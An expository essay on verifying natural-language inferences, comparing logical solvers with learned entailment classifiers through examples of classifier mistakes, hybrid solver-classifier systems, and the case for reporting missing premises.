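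Consistency checks are weaker still. Hall and Eiers planted one defect in each of the 64 requirements, and every altered set remained consistent. One defect reversed the requirement that the machine disconnect the patient's filter and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is too cold. VERIMED caught 63 of the 64 defects by comparing each altered formula with the original. This comparison is useful when someone edits a requirement, but it requires a trusted original formula. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures whether a translation is faithful.

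### Classifiers that skip the translation

A learned entailment classifier is a language model trained on labeled pairs of sentences to output "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". It doesn't use formulas, so it avoids errors such as a reversed implication, but it can learn shortcuts from its training examples.

In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier called DeBERTa on statements that language models had extracted from short texts. The classifier judged that the text "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing" entails "girl steals". It also judged that a man who anticipated cold weather on a trip experienced cold weather. In both cases, it treated a person's claim or expectation as fact. It also found strong support for the fragment "Bar is at", apparently because the words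 matched.

A logical translation could avoid the accusation error by using a formula such as Accused(associate, girl), which implies nothing about theft, but only if the translator kept the accusation separate from the act. The language model that extracted "girl steals" had also labeled it a fact, so a solver using that model's output would have repeated the mistake.

Classifiers also make the opposite error, failing to recognize claims that the source supports. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a classifier given the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" labeled as neutral the claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The classifier hadn't received the previous sentence, which explained what "it" was. Adding more context often exceeded the input limit of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. *SEVA*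 (2026) describes a more recent verifier, trained to name the type of error it finds, that rejected "reduce emissions" as a paraphrase of "lowering greenhouse gas output" on the grounds that "emissions" was broader. The paper attributes the mistake to training that rewarded naming a specific error more than approving a claim.

These mistakes are harder to audit than a solver's because a classifier returns a label and some probabilities, with no formula to inspect. With a solver, anyone who suspects the badge rule can read the formula and find the reversed arrow.

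Some systems, such as the one in Lalwani, Kim and colleagues' *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2025), use a classifier to supply background rules and a solver to test the argument. In one example, the premise is that a boy is jumping on a skateboard, and the conclusion is that he is doing a skateboarding trick. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone. But the classifier classifies jumping on a skateboard as entailing doing a trick, the system adds this as a general rule, and the argument passes.

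With GPT-4o, this method was 80% accurate at separating fallacies in climate news from valid arguments, compared with 70% when the model judged them directly. On fallacies collected mostly from quiz websites, however, the method was 78% accurate, compared with 96% for direct judgment. The solver also treats whatever the classifier supplies as true. In another example, the system added a rule that anyone who likes cheese loves it. The classifier and DeBERTa learned from the same collection of sentence pairs. If the classifier made DeBERTa's mistake, the system would add a rule that anyone accused of stealing steals, and the solver would prove the girl guilty.

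### Whether common-sense inferences are errors

Contracts give the clearest case for strictness. Wang and colleagues' guidelines state that "the provider may terminate the agreement" doesn't entail that the provider must give advance notice, even if notice is customary. A provider that terminates without notice will point out that the contract doesn't require it, and a checker that had silently added the custom would have misled the customer. *Fyan* (2026) makes a similar case for libraries of formal mathematics. A false alarm requires one more attempt at translation, whereas a missed error affects every later proof that relies on it.

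But almost no ordinary text states everything its readers need. Another clause in the contract study covers everything one party discloses to the other, whatever form the disclosure or the record of it takes. The proposed conclusion is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Wang and colleagues label the pair neutral because the inference assumes that speaking is a way of disclosing information, which neither party is likely to dispute. If a check flagged every such assumption, a lawyer would soon stop reading its warnings.

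People don't apply a single standard when they judge inferences. De Santis and colleagues asked them to classify the extracted statements as stated in the text, deducible from it, or wrong. For texts about social situations, people rejected 7.0% of the statements from Mistral Large 2, while the model rejected 22.5%. For shorter, more factual texts, people rejected 10.9% and the model 14.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants also differed, with students judging the social texts and paid online workers the factual ones. People accepted many inferences that the texts didn't strictly entail, but not the inference that the accused girl was a thief.

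Logic can show where an inference needs an extra assumption, but not whether the people involved would accept it. The notice period and the spoken information both fail the strict test, but they deserve different treatment because someone might well dispute the first assumption and hardly anyone would dispute the second. Even "Lee holds a badge, so Lee may enter" may be reasonable to someone who knows that the building has no other entry requirements.

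### Reporting the missing premise

A checker can report that the conclusion of such an inference is undetermined and name a premise that would support it, rather than approving the inference or calling it an error. For Lee, the report might read, "This does not follow from the rule. It would follow if a badge were the only requirement for entry." A security guard could then confirm or reject the assumption without reading any formulas.

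Wang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a tool of this kind for lawyers. A solver would search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that changes the result from "neutral" to "entailment" or "contradiction", and the lawyer would decide whether to accept them. The search also needs candidate assumptions, because a solver can combine assumptions but can't assess whether they are sensible.

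A language model can suggest the missing premise in an *enthymeme*, an argument that leaves a premise unstated, such as "the forecast predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella". In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), a model proposes the missing premises, and a logical test checks whether the claim follows once they are added. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) applies the approach to contradictions and neutral pairs as well as entailments. VeriCoT similarly generates premises that a user can inspect.

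The suggested premises can be invented. In one argument in the enthymeme paper, a writer claims that comment sections have not failed, because they add a lot to an article and the writer looks forward to reading them. The paper's example of a missing premise is that comment sections are "a welcome distraction from my work", but the writer never mentions work.

A broader assumption is sometimes more useful to report than the smallest one that completes the inference. "If Lee holds a badge, Lee may enter" completes the inference about Lee but only restates it. "Anyone with a badge may enter" assumes more and is easier to check against the building's policy. A countermodel can make the choice clearer, for example one in which Lee holds a badge but hasn't done the safety training. The verdict should remain "undetermined" until someone accepts the extra premise. Otherwise, the checker makes the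 same unsupported inference as the model.
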